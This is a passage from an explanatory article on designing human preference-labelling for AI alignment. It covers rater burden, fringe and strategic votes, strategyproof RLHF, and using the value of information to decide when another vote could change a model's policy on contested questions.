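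The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose 20 of a developer's 1,000 raters belong to a minority group, and the developer wants 20 votes from that group and 20 from everyone else on each of 500 contested questions. Every member of the group would have to answer all 500, while the other raters would answer about ten each.

Developers can reduce these burdens by paying raters for their time and letting them skip questions. The raters in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study could answer "I don't know", and they did so 331 times. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose how to respond, for example with a ranking, a range of scores or a comment. But if developers discard skipped questions, they will lose data from people who are torn.

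### Fringe and strategic answers

Selection rules that favour disputed items can also waste votes on questions where only a few raters hold a fringe view. Suppose 100 questions in a pool of 10,000 divide people evenly, and on each of the rest 98% of raters agree and 2% give a fringe answer. With three votes per question, about 657 questions would show a split, and about 582 of those would be ones on which 98% of raters agree.

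The developer could fix most of this with a second round, collecting ten more votes on each of the 657 questions and keeping those with at least three new votes on each side. On average, this would keep 67 of the evenly split questions and fewer than one of the others. But this assumes that fringe raters act independently. A coordinated group could concentrate its votes on a few questions, especially if its members can vote from several accounts.

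People may also misreport their views to influence the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If all three report honestly, the average is 5, but the first rater can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 in both cases, so the first rater gains nothing by exaggerating. But on contested questions, the median also doesn't reflect how strongly an honest minority objects.

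*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single strategic rater can make existing methods perform almost arbitrarily badly, and that, without further assumptions, any method immune to manipulation must fall short of the best possible policy. The risk of manipulation depends on how much freedom raters have. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in an idealised case where raters can change which reply they choose but not how strongly their choices count, RLHF approaches a voting rule that rewards honesty.

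### When a label could change a decision

A label is worth collecting if it could lead to a better decision. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) measures this by the expected value of information, which is the expected value of the best decision after the answer minus the value of the best decision now. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also subtracts the burden of asking:

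$$\text{value of asking} = \mathbb{E}_y\big[V_{\text{after } y}\big] - V_{\text{now}} - \text{burden}$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $V$ is the expected value of the best available decision. If no answer would change the decision, the first two terms are equal and asking takes effort without any benefit. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) makes the same point about preferences in general: complete information takes effort to collect and is usually unnecessary for choosing the best option.

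Suppose a developer wants the model to present both views if at least 20% of people hold each one, and to answer directly otherwise. Nobody has yet voted on whether a doctor may follow a request to die that a patient wrote before developing dementia. The developer thinks it equally likely that people are evenly split or that 90% favour reply A. Choosing the right policy is worth 1 and choosing the wrong one is worth 0, so choosing without a vote has an expected value of 0.5.

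With one rater's vote, the developer could answer directly if the rater chooses A and set out both views if the rater chooses B. This gives the right policy 90% of the time if most people favour A and 50% of the time if they are evenly split, or 70% overall. The vote is therefore worth 0.2, minus the burden of asking.

By contrast, if 100 raters had already split 50–50 on the original question about the dying father, another vote would have no value for this decision. Even if the next 100 raters all chose A, B would still have 25% of the votes, and the model would still set out both views.

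Votes are most useful when the minority's share is close to the threshold. After a 79–21 split, six more votes for A would bring B's share just below 20% and change the policy. No single vote would do this, so a formula that values each vote on its own would give the next one no value. The developer should estimate the value of a batch of votes instead.

A vote can also matter for one decision but not another. Suppose only four of the 100 raters who split evenly were Catholic, and the developer also wants the model to advise Catholic families in line with their faith. A fifth Catholic rater's vote wouldn't change the general policy, but it could change that advice.
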